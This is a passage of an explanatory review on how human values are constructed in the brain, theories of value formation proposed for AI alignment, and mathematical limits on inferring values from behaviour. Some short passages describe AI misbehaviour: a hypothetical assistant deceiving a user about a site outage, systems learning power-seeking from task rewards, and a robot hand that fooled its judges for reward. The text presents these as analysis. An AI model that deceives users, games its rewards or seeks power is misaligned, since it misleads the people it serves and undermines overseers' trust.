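Much of the conflict disappears if the brain works out an overall value only when it needs one. In *The hierarchical construction of value*, O'Doherty, Rutishauser and Iigaya (2021) argue that the brain breaks each possible outcome into features, some simple and some abstract, and combines them with different weights into an overall judgement. They argue that much of this happens in the lateral orbital and medial prefrontal cortex, as part of a hierarchical process that runs throughout the cortex.

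For the grant applicant, the simple features might be ten pages and four hours in bed. From these and her memories she could build more abstract ones, such as her chance of winning the grant or how she will feel at breakfast. She then weighs the features to judge each plan. If the assistant has just reminded her how badly she slept on Monday, she may give more weight to how she will feel at breakfast than she would have an hour earlier. Each plan would still have an overall value, but only while she was deciding.

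Food is the clearest example. People's beliefs about a food's protein, fat, carbohydrate and vitamin content predict how much they value it. Brain scans show information about these nutrients in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, and information about the food's overall value in both the lateral and medial parts. The medial part seems to combine the nutrient information into an overall value.

The process also takes measurable time. In *Dynamic Construction of Stimulus Values in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, Harris, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people judged appealing and unappealing foods. Activity related to value appeared towards the back of the head 150 to 250 milliseconds after the food came into view, and had moved to the front by 700 to 800 milliseconds. Scalp recordings locate activity only roughly, but one would expect such a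 shift if the brain builds a value in stages instead of retrieving a stored one.

Brain injuries give stronger evidence that a region is needed. *Under construction*, a 2020 review, reports that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe give too little weight to certain complex attributes. When judging art, for example, patients gave less weight than other people to how emotional a picture was, but about as much to simpler qualities such as visual balance. They could still form preferences, but based them on fewer attributes. According to the review, the lateral prefrontal cortex determines which attributes count when only some are relevant to the situation.

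*Bridging across functional models* (Pessiglione and Daunizeau, 2021) takes a similar position between the two camps and treats the orbitofrontal cortex as a network that makes values. On this view, a researcher could find a real value signal in the applicant's brain at eleven at night and still have no reason to expect the same exchange rate at nine the next morning. That agrees with the choice experiments, where people seemed to work out exact trade-offs on the spot. A developer would want to learn which features she uses and what changes their weights. Researchers can list a few nutrients in advance when they study food choices, but nobody has a comparable list for choosing between a career and time with a child.

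### Current goals and bodily needs

In most experiments on valuation, participants try to pick the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the one that best serves their goal. Romy Frömer, Carolyn Dean Wolf and Amitai Shenhav separated the two in 2019 by asking people to pick the best item from a set on some trials and the worst on others. Much of the brain's value-related activity followed how well an item fitted the current goal, so an undesirable item produced a strong signal when people were looking for the worst one. If this activity had reflected reward, it would have risen for desirable items on both kinds of trial. The researchers also found separate signals for reward.

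This makes many earlier findings ambiguous. A scan that shows strong "value" activity when the mother looks at her unfinished report might mean that she finds the report rewarding, or equally that she is trying to finish it. *The whole prefrontal cortex is premotor cortex* (Fine and Hayden, 2021) goes further and describes the whole prefrontal cortex as a hierarchy for controlling action, with the selection of goals at the top.

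What counts as a reward also depends on the state of the body. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a model in 2014 in which the body has a setpoint *h\** for each need, such as temperature or blood sugar, and a reward is whatever brings the body closer to its setpoints:

$$D = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r = D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}}$$

*D* is the total drive, which grows with the gap between each need's present level *h* and its setpoint, while *n* and *m* determine how sharply it grows. Their model was about physiology, but sleep can illustrate it. Suppose the applicant's setpoint is eight hours, sleep is the only need, *n* is 4 and *m* is 2. Her drive is then the square of the gap. Going from four hours to five reduces it from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. Going from seven to eight gives a reward of only 1, and a ninth hour gives −1. So *w* would change with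 every hour she slept, even though her setpoint and the rest of her values stayed the same.

Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield extended this idea beyond the body in 2019. They suggested that people track where they are and where they want to be on several dimensions, and value whatever narrows the gaps. The proposal resembles the control theories of goal pursuit. It supplies the *r* that the dopamine theory leaves out, but it needs an explanation of where the setpoints for things like friendship or achievement come from.

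Animal experiments support the idea that a reward's value depends on need, at least for food. Dudhabhate and Costa report that when researchers make a particular reward less valuable to an animal, for instance by letting it eat its fill, its dopamine response to that reward drops immediately. The original learning theory predicts a slower change, because it assumes the animal must experience the lower value before updating its estimate.

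There is less evidence on how lasting values enter these calculations. In Scientific American's *To Make Better Choices, Understand How Your Brain Processes Values*, the neuroscientist Emily Falk describes experiments in which inactive people reflected on what mattered most to them, such as friends and family, before reading advice to exercise. These participants showed more activity in brain areas linked to value and to the self than people who had not reflected on their values. Those with the largest increases were less sedentary over the following month.

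Falk was describing her own team's work in an interview. The link with exercise is also a correlation, so people who were already more willing to change may have responded more strongly in the scanner. But if reflection does have this effect, people can hold a value for years without it much affecting a particular choice. An assistant could bring a user's choices closer to her values just by asking what matters to her, which would also change the behaviour it was trying to learn from.

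### Seventy teams and one dataset

All these conclusions from brain scans depend on many steps of analysis. Researchers have to choose how to correct for head movement, smooth the images and model the expected response, and how strong a signal must be to count. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) tested how much these choices matter by giving 70 teams the same scans and the same nine hypotheses. All but one of the teams had published fMRI research.

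The scans came from 108 people who accepted or rejected gambles with one possible gain and one possible loss. For one group, the range of gains was twice as wide as the range of losses, and for the other the two ranges were equal. The teams had up to 100 days to analyse the data as they normally would and answer yes or no to each hypothesis. Eight of the nine were predictions about a single group:

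| Predicted brain activity | Teams answering yes, group with wider range of gains | Teams answering yes, group with equal ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex: rises with possible gain | 37.1% | 21.4% |
| Ventral striatum: rises with possible gain | 22.9% | 32.9% |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex: falls with possible loss | 84.3% | 32.9% |
| Amygdala: rises with possible loss | 5.7% | 5.7% |

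The ninth hypothesis was that the amygdala, a region often linked to fear, would respond more to losses in the group with equal ranges. Again, 5.7% of the teams said yes.

No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority on a hypothesis; the maximum possible is 50%. For every hypothesis, at least four teams answered yes, so a researcher who wanted a positive result could have found a method that a team had used to produce it. Researchers who bet money on the outcome greatly overestimated how many teams would answer yes. Those who had analysed the data expected an average of 60% and outsiders expected 69%, but the true average was 28%.

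The top row of the table concerns one of the basic findings behind the common scale, that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with possible gains. Most teams did not find this in either group. Defenders of the scale can fairly reply that the teams agreed more than their yes-or-no answers suggest. Teams often produced similar maps of brain activity but differed over which parts were strong enough to count. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps, they found support for four hypotheses, including the one about gains in the group with equal ranges, which only 21.4% of teams had supported.

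Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. Seven teams produced maps of the effect of gains that were roughly the opposite of everyone else's, and at least four of those teams had failed to separate the response to gains from general activity during the task.

Researchers are still working on the problem. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (2025) uses maps from 55 of the 70 teams to develop better ways of combining many analyses of the same data. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) provides results from 24 typical methods applied to scans of 1,080 people, and describes the root causes of the variation as an open question. The 70 teams' results make any single scanning study poor evidence, but they don't undermine findings that many separate studies share, such as those in Bartra's meta-analysis. Studies that ask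 subtler questions about goals or lasting values often have few replications.

### Could brain data show what people value?

Some researchers hope to use brain data to align AI. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, review a proposal to infer the brain's reward functions by combining inverse reinforcement learning with neural networks and comparisons between species. They describe many proposals in this area as embryonic and warn that a naive copy of the brain would include its biases and capacity for violence.

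A brain signal would be most useful where a person's choices and values differ, as when the applicant works all night and wishes she hadn't. But researchers usually identify value signals by looking for activity that matches people's choices, which Hayden and Niv point out is circular. If the activity of a group of neurons perfectly matched everything the applicant chose, those neurons might encode her values or merely her preferences. To tell which, a researcher would need a case where the two differ and an independent way to know what she values. Experimenters can make people prefer an item just by drawing attention to it, and activity in the supposed value areas changes as well. Yet drawing attention to the item shouldn't change what it is worth to them.

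So brain data can't yet be used to independently check an AI system trained on human choices. They are more useful for showing a developer which models of choice to doubt. For example, a model with one fixed weight for sleep leaves out the applicant's current goal, the hours she has already slept and the options she has, all of which seem to affect how her brain values sleep.

### When a decision to move begins

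Valuation doesn't determine whether a person acts. The applicant may judge that the eight-page plan is better and still keep typing. Experiments on volition examine the step from intention to action, though mostly with movements much simpler than closing a laptop.

Benjamin Libet and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 1983. Participants watched a dot circle a clock face about once every two and a half seconds. They flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, then reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on their scalps recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a voluntary movement.

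When people had not planned the movement in advance, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before it, but by their own reports the urge to move came only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain starts preparing an action before people are aware of deciding, though he thought they could still veto it in the time that remained. Many readers took the result as evidence against free will.

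Critics questioned whether people can time an urge to a fraction of a second while watching a moving dot. In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene raised a deeper problem with the readiness potential itself. The signal is too faint to see reliably in one movement, so researchers line up dozens of recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Schurger and colleagues proposed that brain activity drifts up and down at random and that, if nothing else prompts a person to move, she moves when the drift crosses a threshold.

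Averaging would then create the build-up. The average includes only the seconds before each movement, when the activity is rising toward the threshold. It would therefore show a rise that could be mistaken for preparation, even if the activity had been rising and falling in the same way all along. On this account, the decision comes when the activity crosses the threshold, much closer to the moment when people report the urge, and the early part of the readiness potential isn't a decision hidden from the person.

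Schurger and colleagues tested the drift account by sometimes playing a click while participants waited to move, and asking them to respond to it at once. The fastest responses tended to come when activity had already drifted in the direction of the readiness potential before the click. Participants could not have been preparing for a click they didn't know was coming. The result fits the account but doesn't rule out every other explanation.

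Random drift could plausibly decide when a person moves if they have no reason to move now rather than three seconds later. In 2019, Uri Maoz, Gideon Yaffe, Christof Koch and Liad Mudrik tested whether the readiness potential also precedes decisions made for a reason. Participants pressed a key to choose between two charities. In some trials, their choice could determine which charity received a $1,000 donation. In others, both charities would receive $500 whichever key they pressed. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before those that could affect the donation.

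If that finding holds up, Libet's result may not apply to meaningful decisions. The sample was small, and something comparable could have been happening deeper in the brain without producing a signal at the scalp. Still, the finding shifts the burden of proof to anyone who generalizes from wrist movements to decisions such as choosing a career.

### From key presses to commitments

Even the decisions in the charity experiment are very different from those that matter most for alignment. In Libet's experiment, participants formed the important intention before the recording began, when they agreed to sit in the chair and move their hands from time to time. The electrodes recorded only their brain activity as they carried it out. If the mother decides to be home for dinner every evening, she likewise forms the intention once and then has to act on it hundreds of times, often when something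 at work gives her a reason not to.

The method itself also rules out studying such decisions. Researchers need to average recordings from dozens of similar movements and to know within milliseconds when each one happened. People rarely repeat a decision like having a child, and a commitment may form over months of conversations and second thoughts, with no single moment to match to a recording. To study it, researchers would need the kind of long-term records that are missing for life goals, starting before people had made up their minds.

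Timing is also the wrong thing to measure for building an assistant that respects a user's volition. If the assistant got the applicant to bed by pretending that the submission site was down, her brain activity in the half-second before she closed the laptop could look the same as if the site really were down. To tell whether the decision was properly her own, one would have to check whether what the assistant told her was true.

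## Theories of value formation put forward for AI alignment

Researchers need a theory of how values form to explain how a person came to value what she does, because questionnaires, choices and brain scans can at best show what she values now. An AI system could use such a theory to form expectations about people before observing them, and the theory might also suggest a way to train values into the system. Researchers interested in alignment have proposed several theories for these purposes, mostly in essays and short position papers that rely on other people's experiments.

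The theories differ on why the mother wants to be home for dinner with her son. She may have an instinct, shared with other mammals, to care for her child. His smiles may have rewarded her over the years for coming home, or she may have learned from the people around her what a good parent does. All of these could contribute, so the dispute is about how much each one matters and which ones an AI system would need.

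### Mammalian drives as a starting point

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who with Lucy Biven described seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief and play. Panksepp and Biven linked these systems mainly to regions beneath the cortex, which differ less between species than the cortex does. The care system leads a mother to nurture her young. The panic/grief system distresses a young animal when it is separated from its mother, which drives it back to her.

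On this view, the mother's wish to be with her son comes from the care system, her ability to plan a week around him comes from human cognition, and the idea that a family should eat together at seven comes from her culture. Sarma and Hay suspect that many conflicts between people arise in the cultural part of their values and would look milder if traced back to the drives. They compare this to two friends choosing a restaurant. One wants Indian food and the other Italian, but if the first really wants spice and the second noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit both.

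Sarma and Hay want to use the mammalian systems to improve inference from behaviour. A system that infers values has to start with some assumptions, and better ones would let it learn from fewer examples and so make fewer mistakes while learning. Suppose an assistant observes that the mother leaves work early when her son is ill. She may want to be with him, or she may just dislike her job. Suppose also that each early departure is twice as likely under the first explanation. If the assistant initially treats the explanations as equally likely, it needs five early departures to become more than 95% confident in the first. If it starts out 90% confident that a parent wants to be with a sick child, it needs only two. But if a mistaken theory makes it start at 10%, it needs eight, which is worse than starting with no theory.

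The seven systems are also very general. The assistant could infer from them that the mother probably cares about her son, but not how much overtime pay she would give up for an evening with him. Achievement and tradition, which Schwartz's questionnaire measures separately, do not clearly fit any of the seven.

Sarma and Hay also combine two proposals with different risks. The first is to give an AI system a list of mammalian drives to help it interpret people, and the second is to build the system around a "core mammalian goal structure" of its own. An assistant needs to know that people feel rage, but the second proposal could give it rage of its own, and a developer would need a very good reason to do that.

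Sarma and Hay suggest a test of their idea. Once the technology allows it, researchers could use IRL to infer goals from large collections of videos of people, other mammals and other animals, and compare the results. If human goals resembled those of other mammals much more than those of birds or fish, that would support the mammalian part of the theory.

### Checking the findings first

Wrong assumptions can be worse than none, so the science behind them has to be reliable. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, point out that large replication projects have found very low reproducibility in several fields. They propose that researchers identify the "linchpin" findings about human values, on which many other conclusions depend, and try to replicate those first. Anyone could nominate a study on a shared website, and experts would debate the nominations, perhaps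 through repeated structured surveys.

Sarma, Hay and Safron's candidates for replication include the research on emotion that Sarma and Hay had relied on. Panksepp held that evolution built the basic emotions into the mammalian brain. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people largely construct their emotions through social inference, and that studies claiming otherwise may rest on questionable interpretations and unreliable methods. If she is right, the mammalian part of human values is smaller than Sarma and Hay suppose. Replication alone won't settle this, because the two sides also disagree about what the results mean. Sarma, Hay and Safron recognise this and suggest workshops and special journal issues for such disputes.

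*Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) describes a project already set up to collect nominations. It also revises the list of components to include reward systems that humans have elaborated in their own way, as seen in group membership, storytelling and gift giving.

They call their general approach of deliberately giving an AI system features of human psychology "anthropomorphic design", and cite Kaj Sotala's work as another example. Sotala proposed in 2016 that values are mental representations with an emotional charge that depends on the context. On his account, a value is more like a feeling attached to an idea than a ranking of outcomes, and the brain uses the emotional charge to estimate how much reward to expect.

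### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner also think values depend on context, but they put more weight on what a person has been rewarded for. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, they think values are influences on decisions that reinforcement creates and particular situations activate. They call these influences "shards".

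In CHAI's example of a friendship, a girl visits a friend and tells him a joke, and he smiles. The smile triggers a reward in her brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit him and tell the joke. At first, this may only make her more likely to joke when he is in front of her. As she learns more about how the world works, the same influence, by then a friendship shard, begins to favour plans that lead to seeing him, such as saving her bus fare.

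Pope and Turner describe several shards as bidding for or against a plan. The grant applicant might have one shard for success at work and another for health. Suppose that, at her desk with the deadline on the screen, the work shard bids 3 for typing and the health shard bids 2 for sleep, so she keeps typing. In bed with her laptop, the work shard bids only 1 while the health shard still bids 2, so she closes the laptop. Her *w* would depend on which room she was in.

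The theory also explains why people don't simply pursue whatever gives the most reward. The girl might refuse a drug that would give her more pleasure than any friend, because she judges the plan using the influences she already has, and the friendship shard weighs against it. An adult who wants to eat less sugar may likewise avoid the sweets aisle because a different shard would take over there.

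Pope and Turner argue that genes can't specify most values directly. Each brain learns its own concept of death or friendship and may store it in a different place from other brains, so the genome can't specify where to attach a fear or a desire. It can only supply a way of learning and some simple rewards, such as the taste of sugar or the sight of a smile.

The best evidence for shard theory is that animals learn from rewards, as research on dopamine and reward prediction errors shows. The bidding among shards also resembles an account of decisions in the lamprey, a primitive fish, in which brain regions for different behaviours compete and a deeper structure selects the strongest. But this evidence supports reinforcement learning and competition in the brain generally, and other theories use both.

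Some findings fit the theory less well. Twin studies have found that genes affect people's values. The theory's defenders reply that genes could do so by adjusting how the brain learns, as they presumably do for mathematical ability. It is harder to explain why rats deprived of salt are drawn to cues for extremely salty water, although nothing rewarding had followed those cues before. One of the theory's developers has conceded that a version based purely on learning predicts this less well than theories that assume more innate machinery in the brain.

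Critics also say that the true parts of shard theory were already in the literature under other names, and that nobody has defined a shard precisely enough to find one in a brain or count how many a person has. Without such a definition, supporters can explain almost any choice afterwards by supposing that a shard favoring it was active.

*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, describes the programme's aim as explaining how the rewards a person or an AI system receives relate to the values they learn. If researchers worked this out, developers could choose rewards that produce the values they want. Pope and Turner think it is best to start by studying people, because humans are the only general intelligence known to have acquired values compatible with human ones.

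### Culture, language and social instincts

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, agrees that reinforcement matters but thinks people get most of their values from their culture. A child's brain constantly predicts what it will see and hear next. To predict what adults will praise or condemn, it forms concepts such as fairness and loyalty. Approval and punishment then teach it to treat some of these concepts as good and others as bad.

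On Millidge's account, this judgement spreads to related concepts. If the people a teenager admires keep mentioning thrift and honesty together, she may come to see thrift as good without ever having gained anything from it. Millidge thinks this explains why people adopt whole sets of political opinions that have no logical connection to each other. It would also explain how a conversation or a book can change someone's values, which is hard to explain if values come only from a person's own rewards.

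Innate drives such as hunger still dominate when people are in need. But Millidge argues that once people have food and shelter, these drives don't settle most decisions, and people rely on what they have learned from their culture about how they should act. When the mother asks herself what a good parent would do tonight, she is planning with a concept she learned from other people.

Millidge calls his account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. If it is broadly right, an AI system trained on human writing should form similar concepts of value, because it learns from similar material. Developers wouldn't need to copy hunger or lust, but they would have to get the system to act on its concepts of value, and to keep doing so when it or somebody else searches for loopholes.

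Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain's innate drives, thinks Millidge underestimates them. A person who is warm and well fed still wants other people's respect, and Byrnes sees no reason to treat impressing one's friends as less basic than eating when hungry. His best evidence is that some people grow up in the same society and hear the same moral language as everyone else, but become high-functioning sociopaths. He takes this to mean that innate rewards matter a great deal. It could also mean that such people learn differently from the same rewards. Byrnes admits that nobody knows what the innate rewards are or how they work.

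Byrnes doesn't think innate drives fix a person's values. He says social drives and his own circumstances led him to value integrity, and he now feels some wish to act with integrity even when he is sure nobody would find out. He also uses social drives to explain why people's intentions differ from their actions. For example, someone may keep intending to study Swahili because she enjoys the thought of being admired for it, but not do it because the studying itself is tedious.

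Byrnes and Millidge disagree partly because they expect different kinds of AI. Byrnes expects that the most powerful systems will keep learning from rewards while people use them, as brains do, so their developers will have to decide what counts as a reward. He studies human drives to find out what such a reward function might look like. Byrnes has said he would probably stop studying those drives if he expected, as Millidge does, that systems built around language models will become generally intelligent.

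### Values that began with staying alive

Heylighen starts further back, with the first living cells. An organism constantly has to rebuild itself from food and energy or it dies, so things can be good or bad for it in a way they can't be for a rock, which has no such needs.

Animals that avoid fatal mistakes leave more descendants, so animals evolved what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors", which reject a bad action before it can reduce the animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Later selectors let animals anticipate harm further ahead. Pain makes an animal pull away from a thorn, and an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush altogether. Heylighen adds learned beliefs and social norms as selectors in humans.

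These selectors evolved at different times and deal with different problems, so they often conflict. Heylighen considers the conflict useful because each selector keeps the others from going too far. For example, a hungry person eats freely, and once she has eaten she remembers that she wanted to lose weight. A developer who removed the conflict to get one consistent utility function would lose that protection.

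The biology is well established for the dislike of bitter berries and for bacteria, which change direction when the food around them gets scarcer. It is much weaker for values like fairness. Heylighen thinks people's sense of fairness is rooted in very old instincts, but gives no comparable mechanism.

Heylighen also argues that language models have "acquired preferences" without drives. They don't have to keep themselves alive, and developers select them for being useful, so he sees no reason for them to want power. They absorb values because people mostly write what their readers will find acceptable. For example, a model will complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with something like "wrong" because that is the likely continuation. Heylighen therefore thinks developers should focus on getting models to apply the values they have learned.

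The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. A model can learn what people consider wrong without having a body, but it doesn't need a survival instinct to seek power. If its developers reward it for finishing tasks, and more money or computing time helps it finish more of them, it may learn to acquire both. In response to similar worries, Heylighen argues that no system could search through every possible step towards a goal. A system wouldn't have to, because training could teach it which steps usually help. Heylighen himself notes that reinforcement learning systems exploit loopholes in their rewards.

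### Where the theories disagree

| Theory | Share of innate drives | Part played by language | Do values settle? | Does an AI need the same machinery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarma and Hay | Large | Carries culture, which builds on the drives | The drives are stable, culture changes | It would help, and may be necessary |
| Shard theory | Small: simple rewards and a way of learning | No special part | Perhaps, if shards reach a compromise | Similar learning, with rewards that developers choose |
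| Millidge | Small once basic needs are met | Central | No | Similar concepts, but not the drives |
| Byrnes | Large, including social drives | No special part | No particular reason to expect it | Perhaps, if it keeps learning from rewards |
| Heylighen | Large | Passes human values on to language models | No, and conflict is useful | Not to apply human values, only to have its own |

Researchers could measure how much innate drives contribute to values by recording how strongly infants respond to faces and smiles, then following them into adulthood. If Byrnes's account is right, those early differences should help predict how much the adults care about other people, even among those with similar upbringings. If Millidge's is right, the values of the people who raised them should be a better predictor. Adopted children would be especially informative because they don't share genes with the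 parents who raise them.

The role of language is harder to isolate. Some deaf children spend years without access to a sign language. If they shared fairly and stood by their friends much as other children do, language could hardly be central to those values. Millidge could reply that by "linguistic" he means abstract concepts in general, which language mostly shapes but a child might form without it. He would then need to say which values his theory predicts a child without language would lack.

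Some proposals say an AI system should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. For these proposals, it matters whether people's values settle. Researchers could test this by showing the same people their contradictory answers every few months for several years and letting them revise those answers. If values settle, people should contradict themselves less over time, and their answers should stay the same when they move to another country or change their circle of friends. The kidney studies were too short to show whether values settle.

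Developers could test directly whether an AI needs humanlike social drives to treat people well. They could train two systems on the same text and give only one simulated social drives, such as a penalty whenever a person it deals with is distressed. If both systems treated people equally well in situations unlike anything in the text, even when they could gain by doing otherwise, the result would favor Heylighen and Millidge. If the system with drives did clearly better, the result would favor Sarma, Hay and Byrnes.

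### Whether AI should acquire values as people do

The process that forms human values has produced a great deal of cruelty, so it is a questionable model for AI. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their own field and add that copying an admirable person wouldn't remove it. Even if developers could agree on someone like Gandhi, a copy that had different experiences might turn out differently, as identical twins do.

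They propose that developers identify and copy only specific useful abilities, such as cooperating and understanding what other people think. This works only if the good parts can be separated from the bad ones. In Panksepp's scheme, the pain of separation drives animals towards each other and so sets off care. Removing grief to make a system more stable might therefore also weaken care.

Sarma and Hay's defence is more modest. They claim only that mammalian values are a good starting point, which the system would refine by observing people, and not that they are the same as human values. This is a reasonable answer if the system uses the drives to interpret people, but it is less reassuring if the drives are the system's own goals, because then it might have no reason to change them as it learns about people.

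Even a process that works in people might fail in an AI system. Evolution selected humans for having children, but many use contraception, so training a system for one goal may give it a different one. Pope replies that evolution is the wrong comparison. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed him, describes shard theory as focusing on what AI training shares with human learning within a lifetime. People do often come to care about what rewarded them as children, such as their friends.

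But children also grow up among people who can notice when they lie and who have some power over them, which might not be true of a very capable AI system. Defenders of shard theory answer that the important factor is which thoughts get rewarded, and that developers have far more control over an AI's rewards than any parent has over a child's. Critics point to a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object. The hand only looked as if it were holding the object, but the people judging it rewarded it for success.

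The defenders say that such a reward needn't teach a system to deceive, because it strengthens whatever computation produced the movement, and that computation may not have involved any thought of fooling anyone. This is a fair point about the robot hand, but it makes the theory harder to use as a guide to training. If the effect of a reward depends on the thoughts behind an action, developers who see only the action can't know which value they are strengthening.

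## Mathematical results on inferring values from behaviour

Working out what a person already values from her actions alone is also hard. Any method has to assume something about how her values lead to her choices, including how she makes mistakes. Several mathematical results show how much the inferred values depend on that assumption.

### Three readings of the same choices

Suppose the grant applicant faces the same choice on many nights and takes the ten-page plan over the eight-page plan 73% of the time. With two options, the Boltzmann formula becomes

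$$P(\text{long plan}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,\Delta)}$$

where Δ is how much more the long plan is worth to her than the short one, and β is her sensitivity to that difference. The formula gives 73% whenever β times Δ is 1, which can happen in very different ways:

| β | Δ | What it would mean | *w*, if a page is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She prefers the long plan and sometimes errs | 1/3 |
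| 0.5 | 2 | She prefers it more strongly but chooses less carefully | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | She prefers the short plan but tends to choose what she likes less | 1 |

Observing more choices removes part of the ambiguity. Suppose she also picks ten pages over nine 73% of the time when she would sleep equally long either way. Then β times the worth of a page is 1, and the two results together give one-third for β times the worth of an hour's sleep. An hour is worth a third of a page whatever β is. Pages and sleep are both worth twice as much to her if β is 0.5 as they are if β is 1, but she ranks all plans in the same order in both cases.

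The sign of β is still undetermined, however. If β is −1, a page is worth −1 to her and an hour of sleep −1/3, which would mean she dislikes both but keeps choosing more of them. An assistant that believed this would help her write less and sleep less. No further choice could prove the assistant wrong, because reversing the signs of β and all her values leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

Anyone would dismiss this reading based on what they know about people, but her choices alone don't rule it out. It is harder to dismiss when the reversal affects only one part of her life. For example, she might prefer to sleep but still reliably keep typing at midnight because the document is open in front of her.

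### Behaviour fixes only a pair

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this problem. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a decision procedure, which turns reward functions into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and habits. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows how the world works and what the person would do in every situation.

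Even then, any reward function fits her behaviour. The proof pairs the reward function with a decision procedure that ignores it and outputs what she does. An AI system meant to serve her then has no safe option. Whatever it does, there is some reward function that fits all the evidence and under which its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule doesn't pick out the right pair. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

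The proof starts from the fact that applying the decision procedure to the reward function yields her behaviour. A program for the pair, plus a short instruction to apply the procedure to the function, is therefore a program for the behaviour. So no pair that fits her behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour.

But a few extra lines of code can turn a program for her behaviour into any of three absurd pairs. In one, she wants nothing and simply acts as she does. In another, she is perfectly rational, and each thing she does is exactly what she wants at that moment. In the third, she is perfectly irrational, and each thing she does is what she most wants to avoid. All three are about as simple as any pair that fits her behaviour can be.

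A more worrying rival also starts from the pair of rewards and decision procedure that describes her correctly, but it reverses all the rewards and has the decision procedure reverse them back before it decides. This pair produces the same behaviour and its program is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish her values from their exact opposite.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as "reverse the sign" and "pick the largest" are short. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol, but they would already have to know it.

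Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, partly because it has to contain a lot of detail about people's biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Also, people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may change her mind about it during one conversation. If they are right, Occam's razor favours the absurd pairs over the correct one. Under the usual method of converting simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves a theory's odds, so a correct pair only 20 bits longer than an absurd one would start at about a million to one against. If they are wrong, the reversed pair is still just as likely as the correct one.

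Observing her for longer can't change these odds. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the theorem's authors, explains that if two theories make identical predictions, their relative probability never changes. This does no practical harm in science, where either theory can be used to make predictions, but an assistant that accepted the reversed pair would do the opposite of what she wants.

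People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The theorem leaves open whether machines can learn values from behaviour, but it shows that they would need assumptions of this kind, which they can't get from the behaviour alone.

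### What a wrong model of error does

In practice, developers assume a model of how people choose, and that model is partly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out when a wrong model still leads to correct inferences about people's values, given unlimited data.

The Boltzmann model is fairly robust to errors about how people choose. It correctly identifies the best course of action as long as the person takes the best action most often in every situation and takes every other action at least occasionally. If only the size of β is wrong, it also correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving. A model that assumes people always choose the best option is not robust to any such error.

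The condition for the Boltzmann model fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If the applicant would be better off in bed at midnight but is typing on most nights, the model will assign typing the highest value for her. Observing more nights will only strengthen that result.

In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how large the errors can get. On their scale, an inferred reward function scores 0 if it ranks all ways of behaving as the true one does, 1 if it ranks them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 if the two are unrelated. If a method is wrong about a person's discount rate (how much less she cares about a reward if it comes later), none of the three most common models of behaviour can guarantee a score below 0.5, however small the error. The same holds if the method is slightly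 wrong about how actions lead to outcomes.

An example shows how a tiny error can do so much damage. Suppose a method assumes that the applicant values a reward tomorrow at 0.90 of the same reward today. It could infer that she gets an extra 900 points for going to bed and loses 1,000 points the next morning. At 0.90, the later loss counts as 900 and cancels the gain, so the extra points change none of the choices the method predicts, and her behaviour can't rule them out. But if she actually values tomorrow's rewards at 0.91, the loss counts as 910, and going to bed brings a net loss of 10 points. If everything else about her evening is worth about a point, an assistant that plans with these inferred rewards and her true discount rate will try to keep her up.

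This is a worst case, and a sensible method wouldn't assign a thousand points to getting up. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single contrived reward function can break a guarantee, and that limiting the method to likely reward functions might restore it. But a developer would then have to know which reward functions are likely for people, which requires some of the knowledge of human values that the method was supposed to provide.

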